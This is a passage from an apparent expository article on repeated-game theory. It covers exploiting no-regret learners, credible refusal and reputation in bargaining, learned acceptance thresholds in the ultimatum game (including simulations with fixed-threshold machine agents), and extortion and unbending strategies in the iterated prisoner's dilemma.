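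Swap regret, a stricter measure, detects the mistake. For each action the learner played, it compares what the learner earned in those rounds with what the best replacement action would have earned. Here, replacing Right with Middle would have earned about 495 more. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse, that for any learner without that guarantee, there is a game in which a leader can beat its Stackelberg value by a margin that does not shrink.

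This protection does not help against Bully. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) calls a learner manipulable if a leader can get more than the leader's Stackelberg value against it in some game, and notes that every no-regret algorithm can be led to the Stackelberg outcome itself. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) express the same idea by calling a learner non-manipulable if its opponent can always do best with one fixed strategy. Bully is a fixed strategy, so a learner can be non-manipulable in Chicken and still get 0.25 while Bully gets 1.

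Several learners can hold a leader below its Stackelberg value, but they do not reliably protect each other. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives a game in which two no-regret learners come to coordinate on an outcome where the leader's payoff is 0, although the leader's Stackelberg value is 1. However, Collina and colleagues show that learners with low swap regret can be jointly manipulable, and that the algorithms that prevent this have to solve a hard equilibrium problem in every round.

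The second step of the argument does not hold in general, because the leader's favourite outcome sometimes suits the follower too. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, if Row always picks Bach, Column can still get 1, which is more than its security value of 2/3. In four of the eleven games used in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, a bully's best outcome was also the egalitarian one. A threshold matters only when these outcomes differ.

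In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader can exploit a follower only if the follower remembers past rounds, because a follower without memory just defects. The leader can defect in just under two-thirds of rounds while demanding that the follower cooperate in all of them. It enforces this by threatening to defect permanently if the follower ever defects. If the follower complies, the leader averages nearly 4.33 per round and the follower barely more than 1.

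### When a demand is enforceable

Column will meet Row's threshold only if cheating on the arrangement does not pay. DiGiovanni and Tewari state the condition for punishments of limited length:

K·u ≥ K·s + r + e

Here u is Column's average payoff under the arrangement, and s is its security value. K is the number of rounds for which Row can punish, r is the most Column can gain in one round by deviating, and e is a positive safety margin. The left side is what Column earns by keeping to the arrangement for K rounds. The right side is what it earns by deviating once and then being held to its security value for K rounds, plus the margin.

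For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, u is 3, s is 1 and r is 5 − 3 = 2, so the condition becomes 3K ≥ K + 2 + e, or K ≥ 1 + e/2. One round of punishment is not quite enough, because a defector gets 5 and then 1, the same total of 6 it would get from cooperating twice. Two rounds are enough for any margin e up to 2, because the defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 instead of 9. Tit-for-tat needs only one round because its punishment is harsher than the formula assumes. To get back to cooperation, the defector has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, so it gets 0 instead of 1 in that round.

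The more Row demands, the longer the punishment must be. If Row defects every second round while Column always cooperates, u is only 1.5, but r is still 2 because of the rounds in which both are supposed to cooperate. The condition becomes 0.5K ≥ 2 + e, so Row needs at least five rounds of punishment. As u approaches s, the required K grows without limit, and in this game Row cannot enforce any demand that pushes Column down to its security value.

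In Chicken, r is negative, so taking turns needs no threats. The outcome that is best for Bully needs none either, because the driver who always swerves would only lose by going straight. Enforceability limits what an agent can demand but does not distinguish fair demands from unfair ones.

### The price of refusing

Row can make bullying unattractive without crashing in every round, by playing its half of the fair arrangement whatever Column does. Suppose the drivers take turns according to a fair coin that both can see, but Column ignores the coin and always goes straight. In half the rounds, Row swerves, and Column gets 1 and Row gets 0.25. In the other half, they crash. The averages are as follows.

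| Row's response to a driver who never swerves | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0.25 | 1 |
| Follow the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| *For comparison: both follow the coin* | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Column gets 0.5, but it could get 0.625 if it also followed the coin. Row gets 0.125 less per round by holding Column to 0.5 than it would by giving in.

Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how likely Column is to switch to the fair arrangement. If Column switches with probability p and otherwise never does, refusing gives Row an average of 0.625p + 0.125(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.25 from accepting when p is above one quarter. By the same calculation, if Column is certain to switch eventually, Row gains overall as long as Column holds out for less than three quarters of the game.

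### Carrying out the threat

Once Column has committed to never swerving, refusing cannot undo that choice. Row then gets 0.25 by accepting and 0.125 by refusing, so it will accept if it decides afresh. A Column that foresees this will ignore the threat and bully. The argument therefore seems to need an agent that still refuses when refusing can no longer deter Column.

One reason is reputation. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied two players dividing a sum of 1, each of whom has a small chance of being inflexible. An inflexible player always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that large and rejects anything smaller, much like an agent with a fairness threshold. Otherwise, a player is an ordinary payoff maximiser who can pretend to be inflexible, and does so in equilibrium. If the two demands add up to more than 1, each player waits for the other to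 concede, and the delay reduces both players' payoffs.

Take the simplest version, in which each player has only one possible inflexible demand, a₁ or a₂, and both discount the future at the same rate d. After the first moment, player 1 gives in at the rate

d(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

and player 2 at the rate given by swapping the two demands. This rate keeps the opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding. By waiting, player 2 delays the 1 − a₁ that it could have now, in the hope of winning the extra a₁ + a₂ − 1 if player 1 cracks first.

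The longer a player goes without conceding, the more likely it is to be truly inflexible. Abreu and Gul proved that both players must become certain of each other's inflexibility at the same time, because a player who knows its opponent will never concede has no reason to wait. The player whose reputation for inflexibility would otherwise build too slowly makes up the difference by conceding immediately with some probability. The table works through three cases, giving the formulas and the expected payoffs for a player who is not in fact inflexible.

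| Demands | Chance of being inflexible | Chance that player 2 concedes at once | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1% and 1% | 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 10% and 1% | 90% | 0.58 and 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 1% and 1% | 84% | 0.47 and 0.50 |

In the first case, neither player has an advantage, and delay wastes a fifth of the sum. Each expects only what it would have got by conceding at the start. In the second, a one-in-ten chance of being inflexible is enough to win player 1 almost its entire demand. The third case is encouraging for fairness thresholds because player 2, which asks for more, usually backs down at once against a player who wants only half. Its higher demand makes it concede more slowly, so its reputation builds more slowly. Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears and equally patient players get half each when the chance of inflexibility shrinks towards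 zero and players have a wide range of demands to imitate.

In that model, players divide a single sum and play no game while they bargain. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, extended it to players who keep playing a repeated game until they sign a binding agreement. They used Nash's 1953 theory, in which each player first picks a threat, and the Nash rule then divides the gains, with the outcome of those threats as the disagreement point. A player can secure almost exactly its share under this theory by always asking for that share, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its threat until the other agrees. In Chicken, each driver's best threat is to go straight, so the disagreement point is a crash and each driver's share is 0.625. A driver using this strategy keeps going straight until the other signs an agreement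 to take turns.

The result depends heavily on the contracts. Abreu and Pearce note that without them, a player who gives in has no guarantee about what happens next, and reputation no longer determines a single division. Most learning agents in repeated games have no contracts, so for them the result is suggestive at best.

A second answer is that an agent may refuse because it prefers to. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998), players act rationally on their preferences, but the preferences spread or die out according to the material payoffs they bring. The players play a small version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer either splits 2 units equally or offers a small amount ε and keeps the rest. Some players care only about what they receive, while vengeful players get more satisfaction from rejecting ε than from accepting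 it. Everyone plays everyone else once in each role, and nobody can tell who is vengeful.

Vengeful players, who reject low offers, spread in a small population even though they lose money by refusing and cannot signal in advance that they will. Suppose all proposers in a population of N offer a low amount, ε. A vengeful player gives up ε in each of its N − 1 games as responder. As a proposer, it faces one fewer vengeful responder than a selfish player does, because it never plays against itself, and this saves it one rejection worth 2 − ε. It comes out ahead if (N − 1)ε < 2 − ε, which simplifies to N < 2/ε. The population must therefore be smaller than 10 if the low offer is 0.2, and smaller than 100 if it is 0.02. Vengeful players then multiply until low offers are no longer profitable, and everyone proposes an equal split to avoid rejection.

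Huck and Oechssler extend the result to large populations divided into small groups, which reasonably describes much of human history. The result may not apply to programs that meet thousands of strangers online, since selfish play can persist in groups above the size limit. The mechanism also has little to do with fairness as an ideal. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) model players who bring the same preferences to the ultimatum game and to a version in which the recipient cannot refuse. The players evolved a strong taste for reciprocity but little interest in equality for its own sake.

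A software designer can build in the refusal instead of relying on evolution to produce it. Users in Kolumbus and Nisan's model do something similar when they give their agents preferences that differ from their own. If an agent cannot reconsider, its threat to refuse is credible, although its user might still switch it off. Its threshold also deters low offers only from those who know about it.

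### Opponents that do not notice or adapt

The third step works only if Column can learn what Row will accept. If Column is a fixed program that nobody will ever change, Row gives up 0.125 a round and gets nothing in return.

A Column that does learn may still learn the wrong thing. Suppose it has no memory and cannot see the coin that Row follows. Always going straight earns it 0.5, while always swerving earns 0.375 (0.5 when Row also swerves and 0.25 when Row goes straight), so its best response is to keep bullying. Only an agent that can match its moves to the coin can earn the 0.625. Row could make a memoryless Column swerve by going straight every time, but then Row would be bullying Column and getting 1.

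An opponent needs to know less to exploit an agent than to be deterred by it. Deng and colleagues' leader needs to know the payoffs but not the learner's exact algorithm, because switching halfway works against every learner that follows past totals. Finding the best play against a particular algorithm is harder. In *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) worked it out for one standard no-regret algorithm in two-action zero-sum games, and they had to assume that the opponent knows which algorithm it faces. But a bully can do well without the best play. To be deterred, Column has to know that Row will refuse, roughly what Row would accept, and that giving in will end the refusals. Abreu and Pearce describe how a player can doubt the last of these. If it cannot tell what type it faces, it may hold back from a sensible concession for fear that the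 other is vindictive and will punish it anyway.

One reply is that Column's user can adapt even if Column cannot. A user who sees a bullying program earn 0.5 where others earn 0.625 has a reason to replace it. This works only if refusal is common. Suppose a share f of the drivers that Column meets follow the coin, the rest give in, and Column cannot tell them apart. Bullying then earns Column 1 − 0.5f on average, while taking turns earns 0.625 from everybody, so bullying is the better choice until f passes three quarters. Before that point, each refuser gives up some earnings to discourage bullies, and the drivers who always give in share the benefit.

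### Two agents that both hold out

The four steps don't require Row's demand to be fair. They work just as well if Row demands 0.95 in Chicken, leaving 0.3 for Column, because 0.3 is above Column's security value and Column would do worse by crashing. Column can use the same reasoning to demand 0.95. If both do so, they crash, because their payoffs can total at most 1.25.

Committing to tough terms is risky because the other side may have done the same. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments, Bully, a strategy that makes this kind of commitment, earned an average of 0.91 over eleven games against a Q-learner, but two Bullies paired with each other earned only 0.48 and 0.44. Even so, each side has a reason to commit first, before it has learned anything about the other.

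Unlike mere stubbornness, a fairness standard assigns both agents shares that they can have at the same time, so two agents with the same standard never deadlock over it if both understand the game. In Chicken, 0.625 is the highest threshold that two identical drivers can both satisfy. A driver who asks for that much gives up the chance to exploit an opponent that yields easily, but it can safely play against a copy of itself.

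Agents with different fairness standards may fail to agree even when neither is trying to bully the other. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, with failure to match as the disagreement point, a Row player that follows the Nash rule holds out for a payoff of 3, while an egalitarian Column player holds out for 2. No outcome satisfies both.

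## How acceptance thresholds are learned in the ultimatum game

The thresholds discussed so far were set by a designer or came from an agent's preferences or inflexibility. Agents can also learn thresholds, and the simplest setting for this is the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the offer. The responder's strategy is a threshold, the lowest offer it will accept.

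Any threshold can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If the responder refuses everything below 40%, the proposer's best response is to offer exactly 40%, and the responder then loses nothing by its policy. But if every threat must be worth carrying out, the only remaining equilibrium is the selfish one, in which the responder accepts the smallest possible offer.

### What people offer and refuse

People rarely play the ultimatum game as standard game theory predicts, with the proposer offering almost nothing and the responder accepting. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) traces the evidence to a 1982 experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, in which the most common offer was half the money. A meta-analysis of 96 studies, cited by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, puts the average offer at 41.5%. An earlier survey, cited by de Jong and colleagues, found an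 average of 40%, with responders rejecting 16% of offers.

Rejections are uncommon mainly because proposers rarely make low offers. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of responders refuse offers below 20%. At that rate, offering 20 out of 100 earns the proposer 40 on average, compared with 50 from an equal split that everyone accepts. Even a proposer who cares only about money would therefore prefer the equal split.

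These figures vary between societies. De Jong and colleagues cite fieldwork by Henrich and colleagues in small-scale societies, where offers and rejections differed from the usual pattern but the selfish outcome was still very rare. Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) describes an experiment in four countries. Each participant played ten rounds in the same role, with a new opponent each time, and each pair divided 1,000 tokens.

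| Country | Proposers' most common demand, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 500 |
| Slovenia | 500 | 500 |
| Japan | 500 | 550 and 600 |
| Israel | 500 | 600 |

As players gained experience, behavior in the four countries diverged, and in none of them did demands come close to the selfish 995 or 1,000. A failure to learn does not explain this, because players in the same countries moved towards the theoretical prediction in a different game. In that game, groups of mostly nine buyers bid for one object from a single seller, and theory gives the seller almost everything. By round 10, between about 40% and 70% of bids were at the highest possible price.

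Individual thresholds are harder to measure, and estimates depend heavily on the method. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014) found an average threshold of about 33% of the money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated the preferences of 96 people from their choices in several games, then calculated the thresholds that these preferences implied, which averaged about 3%.

That estimate came partly from six small ultimatum games. In the most unequal one, the responder could take 15 points and leave the proposer 85, or reduce both to 10. Responders who rejected the split lost only 5 points, yet 81% of participants accepted it. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that people may reject less often when they have only two options and when they choose before knowing which role they will play. They treat their estimates as qualitative.

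### Why responders learn slowly

Roth and Erev, like Gale and colleagues, assume no taste for fairness when they explain why low offers don't become the norm. A responder loses little by refusing a small offer, so it is slow to learn to stop refusing. The proposer loses a lot from the same refusal, so it quickly learns to offer more. The responder then rarely receives low offers and has little reason to stop refusing them.

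Roth and Erev apply their learning rule to a simplified ultimatum game in which the players divide 10 units. The offer and the responder's threshold are both whole numbers from 1 to 9. Each player keeps a number, called a propensity, for each of its nine strategies, and plays a strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it just used.

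Suppose the nine propensities start out equal and add up to 10, so each strategy has a probability of 11%.

1. A proposer offers 5 and the responder accepts. The proposer adds 5 to that propensity, and the probability of offering 5 again jumps to 41%.
2. A proposer offers 1 and the responder refuses. The proposer adds nothing, so its probabilities stay the same.
3. A responder with a threshold of 1 accepts an offer of 1. It adds 1 to that propensity, and the probability of using that threshold again rises to only 19%.

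Generous offers also earn the proposer more on average at first. If thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 9, an offer of 5 earns the proposer 2.78 on average, while an offer of 1 earns 1. If offers are spread evenly over the same range, a responder who accepts everything averages 5, and one who refuses only offers of 1 averages 4.89. The proposer therefore has much more to gain from learning than the responder.

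Learning also slows as propensities build up. Once a responder's propensities total 1,000, accepting an offer of 1 changes its probabilities by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Responders may therefore still have high thresholds when learning has almost stopped.

Roth and Erev tested several variants. One dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. Others gave 5% or 10% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies to keep the players experimenting. Some of these also shrank all propensities by 0.1% a round to simulate forgetting. Starting from random propensities, the variant that dropped unlikely strategies typically settled far from the selfish outcome. The variant with both experimentation and forgetting eventually began to approach that outcome, but only after staying far from it for a long time.

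When Roth and Erev started their simulations from people's first-round behaviour, behaviour in the simulated countries diverged much as it had in the real ones. The learning rule uses only payoffs, but the first-round behaviour used to start these simulations already included equal splits.

The same rule leads to a very unequal outcome in a different game. In the best-shot game, two players buy units of a good that benefits both, and only the larger purchase counts. If the first player buys nothing, the second earns the most by buying four units. The first player then earns $3.70 and the second $0.42. In experiments where both players knew the payoffs, every first player had learned to buy nothing before round 10.

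The difference lies in how much a first player risks. In the best-shot game, a first player who relies on its own purchase can earn at most $0.42, so buying nothing is better if the second player buys instead more than 11% of the time. In the ultimatum game with 10 units, the proposer keeps 9 if an offer of 1 is accepted and 5 if an equal offer is accepted, so the low offer is better only if responders accept it more than 56% of the time.

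### Thresholds in a population

Gale and colleagues modeled large populations of proposers and responders dividing 40 units. A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average and less common when it earns less. If all offers and thresholds are equally common at first, offers settle at 9, or 22.5% of the total. Responders end up with a mix of thresholds up to 9, and rejections almost disappear.

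A minority of strict responders is enough to keep offers from falling. A proposer who cuts its offer from 9 to 4 keeps 36 of the 40 units instead of 31, but loses on average if more than 14% of responders refuse the lower offer. Those responders lose almost nothing by refusing offers of 4 if proposers rarely make them. If one proposer in a thousand offers 4, refusing reduces their average payoff by 0.004 units a game.

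That still lowers strict responders' payoffs, so they should slowly become rarer as long as some proposers keep making low offers. To test this, Gale and colleagues added noise, where a small share of each population misreads the game and picks up a random strategy. The table shows the offer that became standard in the long run.

| | Responder noise 10% | Responder noise 1% | Responder noise 0.1% |
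|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer noise 10%** | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| **Proposer noise 1%** | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| **Proposer noise 0.1%** | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Proposers' mistakes produce low offers, which give responders a reason to accept such offers, while responders' mistakes keep reintroducing strict thresholds. The selfish outcome appears only when responders make far fewer mistakes than proposers.

Gale and colleagues expect the opposite, because people pay less attention when little is at stake, as is the case for a responder facing tiny offers. When they made noise depend on the stakes, offers settled at 9 in all sixteen settings they tried. With fixed noise, offers first paused at 7 or 9 even in the cases where they eventually fell to 1. An experiment of ten rounds might therefore be too short to show the fall.

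This is a better explanation of why thresholds persist than of where they come from. When every responder started with a threshold of 4, offers settled at 4. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, find that the results of Gale and colleagues, and of a later model by Rand and colleagues (2013), come mainly from bias in the mutations, the random changes of strategy. A random threshold between 1 and 40 averages about 20, so mutations keep raising thresholds, and selection barely lowers them.

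Gale and colleagues partly concede this. When they made mistakes near zero more common, offers fell below 20%, and they ask readers not to attach importance to the exact figure. But making an even split the most common mistake had almost no effect, because refusing anything less than half was too costly for that threshold to survive. They think people bring their first thresholds from everyday bargaining, where refusing can build a reputation and another deal is often available.

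### When proposers know a responder's record

Reputation directly rewards responders for refusing low offers. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* that fair offers evolve if proposers can find out which deals a responder has accepted in the past. High acceptance thresholds spread in their model because they bring better offers, even though no player values fairness.

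For example, suppose proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1 of the total, and offer 0.1 unless they know that the responder refuses low offers. A responder who accepts every offer gets 0.1. If the proposer knows of a responder's refusals with probability w, a responder who refuses low offers gets 0.5 with probability w and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5w. Refusing low offers therefore earns more on average when w is above 0.2.

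In Huck and Oechssler's model, nobody could recognise the vengeful players, so they did better than selfish players only in small groups. When responders' past decisions are visible, this advantage no longer depends on the group being small. Lenient responders also do worse, because a proposer who would normally offer 0.5 can safely offer 0.1 to someone known to accept it.

### Q-learners that bargain repeatedly

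Two agents who meet repeatedly don't need a third party to report on past deals. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) notes that researchers have studied repeated play much more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the ultimatum game. Q-learning, described earlier for Chicken, is one way to study repeated play in the ultimatum game.

*Decoding fairness* (2024) paired two Q-learners, each rewarded only for its own payoff. The proposer chose a low, equal or high offer, and the responder chose a low, equal or high acceptance threshold, after seeing both choices from the previous round. The equal split became common when the learners gave weight to both past experience and future payoffs. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, report that proposers in this baseline offered half about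 85% of the time and responders demanded half about as often. The remaining choices were low offers and low thresholds.

Zheng and colleagues describe two phases of learning. Strategies that often lead to failed deals disappear first, which eliminates the high demands. Play then moves towards either the equal split or the low offer.

A patient responder can gain by holding out for the equal split. Zhang and colleagues used offers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, so receiving 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, and receiving 0.5 is worth 5. If a responder gets nothing for k rounds and 0.5 in every round after that, the total is worth 5 × 0.9ᵏ, which exceeds 3 for up to four rounds of refusal. With a discount factor below 0.6, refusing even once leaves the responder with less than accepting 0.3 in every round.

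A Q-learner does not make this calculation in advance, so its estimates come to reflect it only if the proposer responds to refusals by raising its offer. The proposer has good reason to do so, because an offer of 0.3 earns it nothing while the responder keeps refusing. Fairness here comes from payoffs alone, although the designers chose the options, so the learners could not settle on 0.4, for example.

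What the proposer can observe matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues tested a version where the proposer saw only its own last offer, while the responder still saw both players' choices. When both learners cared only about payoffs, fairness disappeared completely, and they settled on the low offer and the low threshold. As with reputation, refusing was useful only when the proposer could connect its poor results with the responder's threshold.

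### Adding fairness as a second objective

Zhang and colleagues then put fairness in by hand. Each learner had two tables of Q-values, one for payoffs and one for a bonus r that both players received whenever their payoffs were equal. They chose actions by a weighted sum of the two:

combined value = (1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value

A weight ω of 0 gives the ordinary Q-learner, and a weight of 1 gives a learner that optimizes only for equality. The two learners in each run used the same weight and chose at random 1% of the time. Each run lasted at least 100 million rounds.

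Proposers became fairer as the weight increased, but responders' thresholds did not simply rise. With a bonus of 0.2, the results were as follows.

| Weight on fairness | Proposer | Responder's most common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly offers half, sometimes less | Half |
| 0.5 | Almost always offers half | Low |
| 0.8 | Almost always offers half | Half |

At a weight of 0.2, the responder still needs its threshold to discourage low offers. At 0.5, the proposer offers half even without that pressure, so low offers are mostly accidents. If the responder refuses an accidental offer of 0.3, both players get nothing, which counts as equal, so it receives the bonus, worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It does better to accept the offer, which is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in that round.

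At a weight of 0.8, the same accident is worth 0.06 if the responder accepts it and 0.16 if it refuses. In this one-round comparison, refusing is better once the weight exceeds 0.6, which fits the simulated results. The return of strict thresholds therefore depends on the questionable choice to give learners a fairness bonus for destroying the whole sum. At a weight of 1, the responder used all three thresholds about equally often, including the one that rejects an equal split.

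The proposer can learn to make fair offers when only the responder has the second objective. In the version where the proposer saw only its own last offer, Zhang and colleagues gave the responder a fairness bonus and left the proposer with payoff as its only objective. With a small bonus and a low weight, both players settled on the low offer. As the bonus and the weight increased, the responder refused more low offers, and the proposer learned to offer half.

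These models are possible explanations of human behaviour, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have tested them directly. Other simple learning rules can reproduce the same patterns, so a good match with human offers does not show that people learn like Q-learners.

### Machines that refuse low offers

If thresholds can spread through learning, a few agents with fixed thresholds might change how everyone else plays. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated this with 100 proposers and 100 responders representing humans. These simulated humans tended to copy others in the same role who earned more, while the AI agents never changed their strategy. Offers and thresholds were either 0.5 or 0.1.

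Strict machine responders, which refused any offer below half, increased fairness more than generous machine proposers, which always offered half. When players copied others almost at random, one strict responder was enough to make both human proposers and human responders fair in the long run, while one generous proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the human responders. When players almost always copied whoever earned more, about 58 strict responders were needed, and generous proposers alone had no effect. A mixture also worked if it totaled about 58, such as 20 strict responders and 38 generous proposers.

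Payoffs only partly explain why strict machines have this influence. If every proposer offers half, strict and lenient responders earn the same. Simulated players still occasionally copy the machines, but the machines never copy anyone, so strictness gradually spreads. Song and colleagues set the machines' threshold by hand, and the other responders acquire it by imitation.

The figure of 58 also refers to the share of time a population spends in each state over the very long run, not to the number of machines that would quickly turn an unfair population into a fair one. Suppose all 100 simulated human responders accept low offers. With M strict machines present, a low offer earns its proposer an average of 0.9 × 100/(100 + M), compared with 0.5 for an equal offer. With 58 machines, the low offer still earns 0.57, and it earns less than an equal offer only when there are more than 80. With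 fewer than 80, the first proposers to switch to equal offers earn less by doing so, which makes such switches extremely rare when players almost always copy more successful players.

A third kind of machine predicts each responder's threshold and offers 0.5 to strict responders and 0.1 to lenient ones. This rewards strictness directly, much as reputation does in Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model. When players almost always copied more successful players, about eight such machines were enough in the long run.

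The calculation for reputation applies here too. If all human proposers make low offers, strict responders earn more than lenient ones only when over a fifth of all proposers tailor their offers, which requires more than 25 machines alongside the 100 humans. With only eight machines, a shift to strict responders again depends on unlikely changes in the population.

The tailoring machines were also less reliable when Song and colleagues varied the offers, the number of machines and how strongly players favoured success. They produced almost complete fairness in about 50% of cases, compared with about 88% for the fixed machines, although the two figures are not directly comparable because most tests of the fixed machines put them in both roles. The model also assumes that the tailoring machines always identify a responder's threshold correctly. A machine that misclassified a strict responder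 as lenient would offer 0.1, and the responder would reject it.

Real people may or may not pick up a threshold from a machine. In one behavioural experiment that Zheng and colleagues cite, copying others accounted for about 62% of changes in strategy. But Song and colleagues note that people often treat machines differently from other people and may cooperate with them less.

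## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies that resist it

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can spread an unfair demand over many rounds so that each move looks like ordinary give and take, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game sees an unfair offer before deciding whether to refuse it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies for making such a demand. They let a player who looks back only one round fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other player does.

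Let P be the payoff for mutual defection. An extortionate strategy enforces

own payoff − P = x × (other's payoff − P)

for some x above 1, called the extortion factor. Both payoffs are long-run averages. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P is 1, which is also each player's security value. If a player's surplus is its payoff minus P, an extortioner with x = 3 gains three points of surplus for every point the other player gains.

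### How an extortioner fixes the ratio

A player that bases each move only on the previous round needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. Press and Dyson found their strategies by setting a certain determinant to zero, so these are called zero-determinant strategies. There is also a shorter way to see why they work. Over a long game, a player's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so its changes from round to round average zero. The extortioner sets its probabilities so that the expected change in its cooperation after each round is proportional to its own surplus in that round minus x times the other player's. Since the changes average zero, this difference does too, so the extortioner's average surplus is x times the other player's.

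The table shows this calculation for x = 3. Dividing each difference by 26 gives the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating, which is added to 1 if it has just cooperated and to 0 if it has just defected.

| Last round | Own surplus − 3 × other's | Change | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
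| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more gives the same ratio. The resulting strategy resembles a slightly less cooperative tit-for-tat that sometimes defects after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after mutual defection. Setting x = 1 and dividing by 5 gives exactly tit-for-tat.

Against a player who always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73, while its victim averages about 1.91. The victim cannot do better, because under the fixed ratio it can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and full cooperation maximizes both payoffs. If the victim always defects, both players get 1. A longer memory does not help either. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who looks back one round, any strategy with a longer memory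 does exactly as well as some strategy that also looks back one round.

Raising x increases the extortioner's payoff, but with diminishing returns. At x = 5 the extortioner gets 3.94 and its opponent gets 1.59. As x grows indefinitely, these payoffs approach 4.33 and 1, the same limits as for a leader that threatens permanent defection.

A learner that maximizes only its own payoff will therefore tend to accept extortion. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy that raised its own score, playing against a fixed extortioner with x = 5. The extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94 in all ten runs they plotted and in many others, but they had no proof that this always happens.

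By the egalitarian standard, which assigns 3 to each player, this is exploitation. Press and Dyson noted that if the victim believes the extortioner might change its strategy, the two are in effect playing an ultimatum game, and the victim can defect in the hope of a lower x. With x = 3, the extortioner loses three points for every point the victim gives up. They added that resisting is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy.

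Extortion also fails against another extortioner. If each of two players insists on a larger surplus than the other, both equations hold only if both surpluses are zero. Two extortioners therefore get 1 each, much as two Bullies crash in Chicken. Another kind of zero-determinant strategy can fix the other player's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both understand zero-determinant strategies could agree to set each other's payoff to 3.

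### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson held the extortioner fixed and let its victim learn. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They looked for fixed strategies that would lead a learning extortioner to lower its demand, and called them unbending. An unbending strategy looks back one round and meets two conditions when it plays an extortioner:

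- Neither player's average payoff depends on the divisor (the 26 in the example above).
- The extortioner's payoff falls whenever x rises.

Tit-for-tat shows why the second condition matters. It forces equal payoffs, and the only equal payoffs that an extortioner's ratio allows are 1 and 1. This holds whether x is 2 or 5, so an extortioner that changes x a little at a time sees no change in its payoff and can't tell that a fair demand would raise it.

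Generous zero-determinant strategies do give it that hint. They fix the ratio between the amounts by which the two players fall short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and take the larger shortfall themselves. One of them always cooperates if the other player has just done so. It cooperates one time in eight after cooperating alone and one time in four after mutual defection. Its shortfall is then always twice the other player's. If e is the extortioner's payoff and u the generous player's, the two strategies together require

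3 − u = 2(3 − e) and e − 1 = x(u − 1).

The solution is e = (4x − 1)/(2x − 1), which falls as x rises. The table compares e with what the same extortioner earns from a player who always cooperates.

| x | Extortioner against constant cooperator | Constant cooperator | Extortioner against generous strategy | Generous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
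| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The extortioner does better against the constant cooperator as it raises its demand, x, but does best against the generous strategy at x = 1. When facing the generous strategy, an extortioner that adjusts x to raise its own payoff therefore moves towards 1 and ends up playing like tit-for-tat. Both players then cooperate and each get 3.

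Generosity works only if the extortioner learns. Against an extortioner that stays at x = 3, the generous player gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in. It does even worse against a player who always defects, because it keeps offering to cooperate. It averages about 0.78, less than its security value, while the defector gets 1.89. The defector has a strong incentive to change because it could get 3 by cooperating, but until it does, the generous player keeps getting less than its security value.

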